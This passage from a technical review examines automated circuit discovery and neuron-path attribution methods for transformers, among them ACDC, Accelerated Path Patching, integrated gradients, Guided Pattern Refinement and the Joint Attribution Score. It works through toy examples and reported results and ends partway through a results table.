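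As a compromise, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides prompts into spans, such as the subject and the phrase after it. A language model proposes one division that fits all the examples, and tokens that matter in many of them get their own span. The method still loses differences within a span and the special role of a token that matters in only a few prompts.

### Attention patterns

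An attention pattern determines how much a head copies from each position. The head computes it from queries and keys, which depend on earlier units. Many tracing methods freeze the pattern at its values on one prompt, which turns the head into a fixed linear map. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the normalisation factors and the remaining nonlinearities, so its graph describes the model only near that prompt. A linear graph takes much less computation to search. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), transcoders and the copying part of attention form an exactly linear graph for a given input, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to find and evaluate a circuit in it.

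Freezing the attention pattern hides why a head attends where it does. Suppose a model reads "Mr Brown smiled. Mr" and predicts "Brown". An early head may mark "Brown" as the word that followed "Mr", and a later head may use that mark to attend to "Brown" and copy it. The mark affects only the later head's keys, so with the pattern frozen, this route adds nothing to the early head's score, and the reported path shows only the copying. In Du and colleagues' BERT experiment, most of the gradient in the last attention step of the top path went through the keys, so freezing would have removed it.

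RelP also freezes attention patterns, but Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on the unmodified model, where ablating neurons can change those patterns. If the scores had missed neurons that act through attention, the circuits could have been less faithful, but this doesn't seem to have happened much on their grammar task.

A graph can also have no nodes for attention heads. In *ADAG* (2026), an automated tracing pipeline, the nodes are input tokens, MLP neurons and output logits. If several heads connect the same two neurons, *ADAG* combines their contributions into one edge.

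Tracing the attention patterns brings back many of the candidates that freezing them removed. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so every active unit at the query position can combine with every active unit at the key position. With 100 active units at each, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head. A team at Fudan University has nevertheless added attention nodes to transcoder graphs. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, offers such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

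### Skill paths

Once the candidate graph is fixed, a researcher can shrink it with one method and look for paths with another. Arora and colleagues rank edges only among 1,000 neurons they have already selected. Other searches cut the graph with attribution scores, then with a learned mask. In models trained with mostly zero weights, training has already removed some of the edges. Chen and Yang (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, looked for whole paths. They first reduced the graph to a small, faithful subgraph, then searched it for the paths that belong to a particular skill.

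Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, describe a version with three steps, which they tested on GPT-2 small. The first, decomposition, deals with the fact that several paths meet inside an MLP block, where removing one changes the others. They split the block's output into separate terms:

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + Cps(X)

X is the layer's input and Cps is a compensation term. Suppose the block leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, with attn(X) = 3 and X = −1. The left side is 2, the first two terms on the right are 3 and 0, and the compensation is −1. The equation always holds because the compensation is defined as the left side minus the first two terms on the right.

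This gives 29 components per layer: the unchanged input, 12 heads, the MLP block, 12 combinations of a head with the MLP block, two compensation terms and a bias term. Only the first 26 can be steps in a path. An effect that arises only when two inputs combine in the MLP block is therefore part of a term that no path contains.

The second step is pruning, by default with ACDC, which produces a separate circuit for every ten samples. The third step, causal mediation, is meant to isolate the skill. When a model reads "Generate a question with a" and predicts "question", the prediction may come partly from repeating an earlier pattern, partly from other skills and partly from the last word alone. Chen and colleagues therefore make two altered versions of each text, one for the other skills and one for the last word, and prune on those as well. A path's score is the share of samples in which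 it appears in the original circuit but in neither of the other two. If a path appears in eight of ten original circuits, and one of those eight times it also appears in an altered version's circuit, its score is 0.7. Chen and colleagues found the best trade-off with a threshold of 0.6 to 0.7. The score measures how often pruning kept a path, not how strongly the path affects the answer, even though the step is called causal mediation.

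The method found 325 paths for attending to the previous token, 466 for repeating a pattern and 537 to 622 for learning from examples in the prompt. Removing a skill's paths left at most 1% of the original predictions intact on that skill's samples, while removing about 500 random paths left 18% to 30% intact.

This is evidence that the paths matter, but weaker evidence that they belong to a particular skill. Removing 50 random paths left 46% to 62% of the predictions intact, so the model's output is fragile to this kind of intervention. Removing the paths of any one skill also destroyed at least 92% of the predictions for every other skill. Chen and colleagues believe that the harder skills include the simpler ones, which would explain some of this, but in that case the test can't distinguish one skill from another.

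Repeating the analysis with five pruning methods provides better evidence. Between 67% and 79% of the edges in the pattern-repetition paths also belonged to the previous-token paths, whichever method did the initial pruning. For the circuits before mediation, the overlap was only 5% to 19%. However, the layers in which the skills appeared depended on the pruning method.

Chen and colleagues report no measured time saving. They estimate that the number of model runs in one search round is proportional to L²N², for L layers with N components each. This is on the order of 100,000 runs for GPT-2 small, and they list the amount of computation among the method's limitations.

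### Accelerated Path Patching

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation they saved by discarding heads before the search. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, builds on path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen receiver with its value on a counterfactual input. The search begins with the logits as the receiver, then uses heads with a large enough effect as the next receivers, and continues towards the input. This takes many runs in a large model, so Accelerated Path Patching first uses a technique from model compression to discard heads.

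That technique, FLAP, scores heads by their weights and activations and needs only a few forward passes. On its own, it often discards heads that respond only to a particular pattern in the text. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the activations on the normal and the counterfactual input. This version tends to discard heads that behave almost identically on both inputs, such as a head that always attends to the previous token. They run both versions, keep every head that either one selects, and apply path patching to the heads they kept.

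The tests covered five tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The first cut removed at least 56% of the heads. The abstract gives 56% as the average, but the results for the individual tasks average about 65%. The complete search needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model.

The circuits restored 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching, and were slightly smaller. The worst losses came from the first cut. On GPT-2 large, when the task was choosing between two names, ordinary path patching found 193 heads. The filter kept 220 of the model's 720 heads, including only 53% of those 193, and the final circuit restored 68% of the logit difference instead of 93%.

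Losing heads that path patching would have selected does not always make the circuit worse. On a pronoun task with the same model, the accelerated search found a circuit of 23 heads that restored 80%, while ordinary path patching found 73 heads that restored 74%. Both searches leave out MLP blocks, and Andersen and colleagues note that tasks such as recalling facts rely heavily on them.

### Units that matter only together

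The first cut usually scores units one at a time, which can go wrong when two units do the same job. Suppose the output is the larger of *a* and *b*, and both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a filter that ablates single units in the full model scores both 0 and discards them. The output then drops to 0. ACDC avoids this by testing each removal in the graph that remains. Once *a* is gone, removing *b* would change the output, so *b* stays. But the reported circuit then omits the redundant path through *a*. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a real example of such redundancy.

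FLAP does not ablate anything, so it would probably keep both units if their activations were large. But it could discard a head whose weak output is amplified by a later head. Andersen and colleagues say that pruning ignores how heads interact, which they see as one reason it can't replace path patching.

Some of these losses take little compute to detect before the second stage. Low faithfulness in the remaining graph means that the cut removed something necessary, as it would if both *a* and *b* were gone. If only *a* is gone, faithfulness looks perfect, and a completeness test is needed to reveal the spare route. Neither test shows whether a discarded unit would have changed the reported path. Checking that requires loosening the first cut and running the search again, which gives up part of the saving.

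## Building one path layer by layer with integrated gradients

The simplest way to search what remains after the first cut is to build a single path layer by layer, choosing one unit each time and never revisiting a choice. In a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, this means comparing 36,864 candidates instead of 7 × 10⁴¹ paths. Two methods work this way, one on BERT and one on image models, and both score candidates with integrated gradients.

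### Saturation

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change, which can be misleading when an effect has levelled off. Take f(x) = min(1, 2x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x accounts for all of it. But the function is flat above x = 0.5, so the gradient at x = 1 is 0. This is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function on a different scale to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

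IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). For f, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second, so the average gradient and the score are both 1.

In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. Five evenly spaced steps ending at x = 1 fall on 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the gradients are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. With one step it is 0 again, because the only point is the input itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 gradient computations as the usual range.

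The sum of all inputs' scores shows that five steps are too few. It should equal F(x) − F(x′), which is 1 here, but it falls short by 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes a variant that places the steps better by sampling mostly where the model's output changes, which for f would be the first half.

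### Two kinds of path

The integration path is the line from x′ to x. Its points are versions of the same input, from blank to complete, and all components of the input change together along it. A neuron path instead runs through units inside the network.

The route from x′ to x affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If x₁ changes first and x₂ second, the output rises only during the second change, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable inputs equally. They also claimed that it is the only single path that does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic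 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

The points between a blank input and a real sentence are not themselves sentences. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that integrated gradients performs poorly in large language models for this reason, after comparing one of its own scores with and without the integration. Integrated gradients does better in the benchmarks in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), at least when the units are heads and MLP blocks. These benchmarks use CPR, which measures how well circuits of many sizes recover the model's performance. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while input times gradient, which uses only the gradient at the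 actual input, scored 0.14 on all four. On four agreement tasks, the two methods scored almost the same (1.10 to 1.27 for integrated gradients and 1.10 to 1.26 for input times gradient). The benefit of the extra steps therefore seems to depend on the task.

Integrated gradients can be applied to a neuron inside the model in two ways. The first moves the input from the baseline to its actual value and lets the neuron's activation change with it, as in conductance, a score that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2019. The second keeps the input fixed and scales the neuron's own activation up from 0, as Dai and colleagues did in 2022 to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT. The results can differ a lot. For example, a neuron that is just as active on the baseline as on the real input scores 0 on the first method, since its activation never changes, but may score highly on the second. The BERT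 method below moves the input, and the method for image models scales the neurons.

### Guided Pattern Refinement

Lu and colleagues search BERT using Guided Pattern Refinement, which refines a pattern one layer at a time. Its units are embeddings, each the residual stream at one word after one layer, rather than MLP neurons.

To compare patterns it needs a score. The pattern influence of π is the total over all the paths p that π stands for:

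I(x, π) = Σₚ E_z [ ∏ᵢ ∂pᵢ(z)/∂pᵢ₋₁(z) ]

The product runs over the edges of one path, and E_z is the average over points z on the integration path. Lu and colleagues use the embedding of BERT's mask token as the baseline because they consider it a word without information.

Written like this, the score still requires a list of paths. Lu and colleagues prove a chain rule that removes the need:

I(x, π) = E_z [ ∏ᵢ ∂πᵢ(z)/∂πᵢ₋₁(z) ]

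The product now runs only over the units named in the pattern. This works because the derivative of one unit with respect to an earlier one includes every route between them. In the four-neuron network, with the edge weights given earlier, the pattern [input, C, output] covers three paths with products of 1, 4 and −2, which add up to 3. By the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of C with respect to the input (3) by the derivative of the output with respect to C (1) also gives 3.

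The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with the pattern [word, output].
2. Insert each embedding of the first layer in turn and compute the pattern influence.
3. Keep the embedding with the highest influence, and do the same for the next layer.
4. Once every layer has an embedding, go through the neighbouring pairs and choose, for each, the attention head or skip connection with the highest influence.

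If a word counts against the right answer, the search looks for the strongest negative influence instead.

On the four-neuron network, inserting A gives 2 × 1 = 2 and inserting B gives −2 × −2 = 4, so the search takes B. From B, the scores are −2 through C, 8 through D and −2 straight to the output. The search takes D and ends with a path worth 8, the strongest of the nine. B won because its score included everything that comes after it. A search that used only the weights of the edges from the input would have chosen A, whose weight is 2, over B, whose weight is −2.

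A ten-word sentence in a six-layer BERT needs about a hundred such evaluations per word. With 50 points on the integration path, the search took around half a minute per sentence on one GPU.

### The BERT results

The 2021 experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, with six layers for the grammar tasks and 12 for sentiment. Lu and colleagues tested each pattern by setting all other units to zero and measuring how often the model still preferred the correct one of two answers.

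| | Subject-verb agreement (four tasks) | Reflexive pronouns (number, gender) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model | .96–1.0 | .83, .73 | .92 |
| Keeping one embedding per layer for each helpful word | .96–1.0 | .98, .99 | .97 |
| The same, with each layer's embedding chosen separately by conductance | .88–.93 | .71, .95 | .94 |
| Keeping one head or skip connection per layer as well | .56–.70 | .78, .89 | .86 |
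| Share of the influence on these narrower patterns | .16–.21 | .18, .14 | .01 |

The second row is the main result, and it is better than one might expect from such a drastic intervention. Random patterns with the same number of embeddings scored between .52 and .60. The third row uses the same kind of attribution but picks each layer's unit independently, so the difference of a few points between the second and third rows is roughly what building a path adds. The difference was large only for the number of reflexive pronouns (.98 against .71).

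These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the test keeps one embedding per layer for each word with a positive influence, so a sentence with five such words may keep up to five embeddings in a layer. Second, the search uses the right answer to select words, keeping those that favour it and dropping those that favour the wrong one. This is probably how accuracy on the gender of pronouns could rise from .73 to .99, but a reduced model that corrects the full model's mistakes does not faithfully represent the full model.

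The narrower patterns are closer to a path in the usual sense, since each leaves a single route per word. On the agreement tasks, they contained roughly two millionths of all paths but carried about 0.2 of the helpful words' influence. When the model ran on these paths alone, however, its accuracy fell to between .56 and .70, where guessing would give .50.

On sentiment, the concentration was only about 0.01. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger model or the more diffuse nature of sentiment might be responsible, but both changed at once, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment. Some decline with depth is expected. If every layer passed on the same fraction of the influence, a concentration of 0.2 after six layers would become 0.04 after 12 and 0.0002 after 32. This extrapolation is crude, but it gives reason to doubt that one path will explain much about a model the size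 of Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a greedy choice can miss

Guided Pattern Refinement is greedy: it makes the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it may not find the best path. Suppose two paths run through neuron *a*, each with an influence of 0.3, and one path runs through neuron *b*, with an influence of 0.5. The pattern influence is 0.6 with *a* and 0.5 with *b*, so the search inserts *a*. It then has to choose one of the two paths through *a* and ends with an influence of 0.3, although the path through *b* has 0.5.

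The loss can grow with depth. If the 0.6 that passes through a splits in half at each of 11 further layers, the final path carries about 0.0003, while b's single path still carries 0.5. The search favours units from which many routes lead on, but reports only one of those routes. Neuron a does matter more than b if we count everything that passes through it, but it is a mistake to present the resulting path as the strongest one.

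The method can also drop a unit whose continuations cancel each other out, as threshold methods can. Retaining several partial paths at each layer would keep b in this example, but it wouldn't work in every case.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not find the optimum, so an appendix compares its results with random patterns. They drew 1,000 random patterns for each of 100 words from sentences with a relative clause. The pattern the search found was stronger than an average of 999.96 of the 1,000 at the level of embeddings, and stronger than all 1,000 once heads were included. The results for sentiment were as good or better.

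Random patterns are a weak comparison, so this near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. An average of 999.96 means that four of the 100,000 random patterns were stronger than the one the search found. A word in a ten-word sentence has about 10⁵ patterns of embeddings in this model, so we would expect about four of them to be stronger. That is still a very good result for a greedy search. With heads included, there are more than 10¹⁰ patterns per word, and a sample of 100,000 could easily contain no stronger pattern even if hundreds of thousands exist. Random patterns also jump from word to word, whereas strong ones consist mostly of skip connections, so the sample contains few of the patterns most likely to beat the search's result.

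A tougher test would be to replace one unit at a time in the reported path and check whether the score improves. For the embeddings, ranking all 10⁵ patterns for a few words might even have been feasible.

### The Joint Attribution Score

Lu and colleagues used whole embeddings as units. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to single MLP neurons. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

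Wang and colleagues first scored neurons one at a time by scaling each activation up from 0. In two models of almost identical architecture, one trained with labels from the start and one first trained to fill in missing parts of images, the highest-scoring neurons lay in nearly opposite layers. The researchers took this to mean that individual scores miss how information travels, and decided that a path should have a neuron in every layer. They also cite the human visual system, where the nerves between the eye and the visual cortex matter as well as the two ends. But information can bypass a layer's neurons through the skip connection, so requiring a neuron in every layer is an assumption about the model that the first experiment didn't establish.

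Their Joint Attribution Score (JAS) scales all the neurons on a partial path together. Let w̄₁, …, w̄_N be the activations of the chosen neurons in the first N layers, and F the probability of the right class when those neurons are set to given values. Then

JAS = Σₙ w̄ₙ ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw̄₁, …, αw̄_N)/∂wₗ dα

The search is short:

1. In layer 1, compute the score of each neuron alone and keep the highest.
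2. In layer 2, compute the joint score of the chosen neuron with each neuron of that layer, and keep the best partner.
3. Continue to the last layer, always adding the neuron that gives the highest joint score.

Following the definition literally takes about 740,000 gradient computations per image for 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and 20 integration steps. Wang and colleagues report 10 to 20 hours per experiment on a validation set of 50,000 images, or around one second per image. They mention computing the integrated gradients in parallel but don't explain how. One shortcut is to scale a whole layer at once and read every neuron's gradient from the same backward pass. This would be much faster, but it would score each neuron while its neighbours are scaled down too, which doesn't match the definition.

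### A problem with the formula

The first sum in the formula depends on neither α nor l, so the score splits into two factors:

JAS = (w̄₁ + … + w̄_N) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα

The score is the sum of the neurons' activations times the integral of their summed gradients. If two neurons have activations of +1 and −1, the activations sum to 0, so the score is 0 however much the neurons affect the output. Suppose the output is 2w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two activations. Setting both to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0, but the score is 0 × 1 = 0.

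The formula can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the output is w₁, with an activation of 1. Adding a neuron that has an activation of 3 and no effect on the output raises the score from 1 to 4. This failure may be more common than the first, because large positive activations are common, while large negative ones are ruled out after the GELU nonlinearity that vision transformers normally use. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so activations after it can't be as negative as in the first example.

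Ordinary integrated gradients would multiply each neuron's activation by its own gradient only:

Σₙ w̄ₙ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂wₙ dα = F(w̄₁, …, w̄_N) − F(0, …, 0)

The right side is the drop in the probability of the correct class when all the chosen neurons are set to 0 together, which is a sensible definition of joint influence. The two formulas agree for a single neuron but differ once the search reaches layer 2. Wang and colleagues' conference version has the same formula as the preprint. The code may compute something else, but the reported numbers suggest that it doesn't compute the ordinary version, as the next table shows.

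Even the corrected score would not measure a path in the sense of this report, because it sets every chosen neuron to a fixed value, so a change in one can't pass through another. When the four-neuron network's input is 1, A's activation is 2, C's activation is 3, and the path through A and C contributes 4 to the output. Setting both neurons to 0 lowers the output by only 1, from 6 to 5, because A also has a negative effect through D. The printed formula gives (2 + 3) × (−1 + 1) = 0, so neither score matches the path's contribution.

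### The results on image models

Wang and colleagues tested their method on four models against two others, one that takes the most active neuron in each layer and one that they adapted from pattern influence. For every image, they set the selected neurons to 0 or doubled their values, and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
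| JAS, most active neurons | −0.0034 | 0.0288 | −0.0065 | 0.0013 |
| JAS, pattern influence | 0.0412 | 0.0841 | 0.1227 | 0.0030 |
| JAS, their own search | 0.4078 | 0.6610 | 1.0086 | 0.0095 |
| Set to 0, most active neurons | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Set to 0, pattern influence | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Set to 0, their own search | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Doubled, most active neurons | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
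| Doubled, pattern influence | +0.46 | +0.83 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
| Doubled, their own search | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

The first three rows prove little, because a search that maximises a score should beat searches that maximise something else, as Wang and colleagues say they expected. A pathway can also meet a selection objective without being critical. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), an earlier paper on image models, constructs a greedy algorithm that deliberately looks for irrelevant pathways, and the pathways it finds still satisfy the objective that other methods had used to select critical ones.

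The scores also don't match the ablation results. The average score on ViT-L-32 is 1.0086. If the score measured the drop in the probability of the right class, it could not exceed 1, and a value this high would mean that the model loses nearly all its accuracy when the neurons are set to 0. The model lost 5.28 points, while MAE-B-16 lost 26.5 points although its score is about a hundred times lower. Too few integration steps could also distort the scores, but the factorised formula would be enough to explain the mismatch.

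The ablations are better evidence, because the search did not optimise for them directly. Removing 12 of the 36,864 neurons lowers performance by 2.4 to 26.5 points, a larger drop than the other methods produce on every model, so the method does find influential neurons.

It is less clear that joint scoring is the reason. The search uses each image's label, because it scores neurons by the probability of the right class, while picking the most active neurons ignores the label. The adapted version of pattern influence may have a similar handicap, since the product of derivatives, as Wang and colleagues print it, ends at the last selected neuron, whereas Lu and colleagues' patterns end at the output. The natural test of joint scoring would be a comparison with the neurons that score highest individually in each layer, using ordinary integrated gradients on the right class. Wang and colleagues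 had such scores from their first experiment, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

A second experiment tests whether the selected neurons are sufficient for classification. For each class, Wang and colleagues used 40 images to find the neurons that appeared most often in the top five of each layer, then removed all other MLP neurons and tested the model on the remaining 10 images. Accuracy was 54.1%, against 53.2% when they kept the most active neurons instead, a small gap given how much better the method did in the removal test. The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret because every test image ran with the neurons chosen for its own class, which could have given the model information about the correct class under both methods.

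### Greedy search with a joint score

The example with a and b also applies to this search. In the first layer, the search scores each neuron alone while the later layers respond as usual, so a's score includes the contributions of both its continuations and the search selects a.

A search that has to pick the first neuron by its individual score can also miss pairs of redundant neurons, which a joint score should detect. Suppose neuron p in layer 1 and neuron q in layer 2 do the same job, so the output changes only when both are removed. On its own p scores 0, so the search will choose any layer 1 neuron with a score of 0.1 over p, and by the time it reaches q, it can no longer select p.

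### Language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have applied the Joint Attribution Score or its search to a language model, and doing so would take considerable computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so 20 steps for each would require about 9 million gradient computations for one prompt at one token position. At a hundred per second, this would take about a day, and a search that kept ten positions separate would take about ten days. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes integrated gradients as computationally demanding in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, even for scoring single neurons.

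Anyone applying the method to language models would also have to settle some questions that don't arise in image classification. One is whether a path may move between token positions. It can only do so through attention heads, which the score doesn't include. Another is which metric to use. Wang and colleagues use probability, but the probability of the right token is prone to saturation, so the difference between two logits would probably be a better choice.

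Recent work on neurons in language models mostly doesn't build paths. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scales one neuron at a time from 0 to its actual activation and averages the gradients, which is the single-neuron case of JAS. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) finds the top neurons for each prompt with a simpler gradient score. It then forms unordered groups of neurons that occur together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Its 40 highest-ranked neurons for arithmetic included 61% to 93% of the arithmetic neurons that an earlier study identified.

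*LIG* (2026) uses the most similar method. It scores the connections inside a BERT layer with integrated gradients, then combines them along paths through attention and the MLP block. The paths stay within one layer, so their number doesn't explode.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a test that could also check a path found by either greedy search. The test measures a neuron's effect on the output, then measures it again while holding a later attention head at its base value. The drop in the effect is the part that went through the head. If blocking both of the heads under study removes less than 5% of the effect, the neuron isn't counted as part of either head's route. The same test would work for two neurons, A and C, in a reported path. If A's effect on the output is just as large with C held at its base value, then that effect doesn't go through C,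 though both neurons may be important.

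## Pruning by threshold

A greedy search keeps one unit per layer, however many matter. A threshold keeps everything that scores above a set value, so the size of the circuit can vary with the behaviour. The choice of score determines what gets lost. The score can be the change in the model's output after removing an edge, the effect of a partial path, a unit's share of the output, or the cumulative influence of the highest-ranked units.

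### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to automate what researchers had been doing by hand, which was to patch one connection after another and keep those that mattered. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole candidate graph and works backwards:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the output.
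2. For each edge into that node, replace the value it carries with its value on a counterfactual input, and run the model.
3. If the error rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat until no nodes are left.

The error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full model G and those of the current graph H, averaged over the prompts:

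KL(G, H) = Σₜ p_G(t) × log(p_G(t) / p_H(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and the divergence is 0 when the two sets of predictions agree exactly. An edge goes if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

Each removal changes the graph in which later edges are tested, so the result can depend on the visiting order. With the weights given earlier and an input of 1, the four-neuron network outputs 6. Let the error be the distance from 6, let removal set an edge's contribution to 0, and let the threshold be 1.5. The edge from B to the output contributes −2. If the search tests this edge before removing any others, the output rises to 8 and the error grows by 2, so the search keeps the edge. If the search has already removed the direct edge from the input, the output is 5 and the error is 1. Removing B's edge then raises the output to 7 but leaves the error at 1, so the search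 removes that edge too.

A full sweep keeps ten edges and all four neurons if it tests edges from later units first, but keeps only six edges and drops C if it tests edges from earlier units first. Both circuits output exactly 6, so we can't use faithfulness to choose between them.

KL divergence adds another source of order dependence, because it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Suppose two words are equally likely. Shifting their logit difference by 0.1 adds about 0.001 to the divergence. Once earlier removals have shifted it by 1, a further 0.1 in the same direction adds 0.024. With a threshold of 0.004, the search would remove an edge responsible for that 0.1 if it tested the edge before those other removals, but keep it if it tested the edge after them. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting of the algorithm. They work from later layers to earlier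 ones, and note that the order affected the results in one of their experiments.

ACDC runs the model once on every prompt for each edge it tests. One search over the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small took eight minutes with 50 prompts on a single GPU, but searches over a finer graph sometimes took several hours when they kept more than a tenth of the edges. This approach is too slow for the neurons of either GPT-2 small or Llama 3.1 8B. At a hundred runs per second, testing the 6 × 10⁸ edges between neurons in GPT-2 small would take over two months, and testing the 10¹¹ in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 30 years. Conmy and colleagues did run ACDC on the neurons of tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered the correct graph.

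Later methods are much faster. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) computes the contributions of all nodes recursively before pruning, and reports cutting the time from hours to seconds. But testing edges one by one, as ACDC does, still seems to be more accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared ACDC with a faster method that ranks edges by integrated gradients, using circuits of equal size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 2% to 15% for the faster method's circuits.

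### What ACDC finds at different thresholds

When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, pruning at a threshold of 0.0575 left nine attention heads, all from the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The heads that push against the correct answer appeared only at very small thresholds. At 0.00398, Conmy and colleagues recovered some of them in a circuit of 443 edges out of 32,923, but that circuit also included heads that the earlier work had not documented. It is unclear whether those extra heads are false positives or the circuit found by hand was incomplete.

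Another task tested a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The higher threshold gives a circuit very similar to the one found by hand, but both have a negative mean logit difference, so on average they assign a higher logit to a wrong variable name than to the right one. Agreement with an earlier circuit is therefore poor evidence that a threshold is right. The circuit with 258 edges does the task slightly better than the full model.

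Conmy and colleagues also tried replacing KL divergence with the logit difference. A circuit can exceed the full model on this metric, and in one early experiment it varied between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single search. When the circuit's logit difference is above the full model's, a search set to match the model's value discards units it would otherwise keep. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence as the least flawed option, although the logit difference worked better on the Python task.

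### The effect of a partial path

Patching an edge changes every path that uses it. Brunello and colleagues apply the threshold to single paths instead, passing a change from unit to unit as described earlier. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), has two versions. The ablation version removes the first unit's output, and the counterfactual version replaces it, so that the first change is

Δₐ = fₐ(x′ₐ) − fₐ(xₐ)

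Here x′ₐ is what unit a receives on the counterfactual input. Evaluating a path this way involves only the units on it, so it takes much less computation than a full run of the model.

The search keeps a list of partial paths, all ending at the logits. It takes one from the list, extends it backward with every unit that could come before it, and measures the effect of each extended path. If the effect reaches the threshold, the extended path goes back on the list, or into the results if it has arrived at the input. The search discards all other extensions, and with them every longer path that would have contained them.

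Brunello and colleagues decided against searching forwards from the input, although a forward search could reuse each message for all its continuations. They rejected it because a partial path that starts at the input has no effect on the output until it is extended to reach the output, and measuring the total effect of all its continuations takes a full run of the model. They tried estimating that total with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the lowest layers, where a forward search makes its first decisions.

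The backward search relies on the assumption that a full path never matters more than its stub, the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when contributions cancel. Suppose neuron s feeds the output directly and receives two contributions, worth +0.5 and −0.45 to the metric. Removing the stub from s to the output changes the metric by only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the search discards the stub and never tests the two longer paths, although the effect of each is more than four times the threshold.

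The assumption would hold if every unit responded linearly and all contributions to a given unit had the same sign. Brunello and colleagues justify it by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence. That may well be true on average, but the search depends on it being true of each important path.

### Results of the path search

With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, Isolating Path Effects found 97.5% of the units in the hand-made name-completion circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The first figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a low enough threshold would return the whole model and so find every unit. The second may underrate the method. Brunello and colleagues attribute it to the large number of possible edges, but the hand-made circuit could also be part of the cause. In the version that Conmy and colleagues used, each head in one group connects to every head in the next, which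 produces 1,041 edges, and they warn that hand-made circuits probably include superfluous ones.

On the name-completion task of the MIB benchmark, the two versions compare with simpler methods as follows. CPR is again the share of the model's performance recovered, and CMD is the distance from the model's behaviour:

| | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
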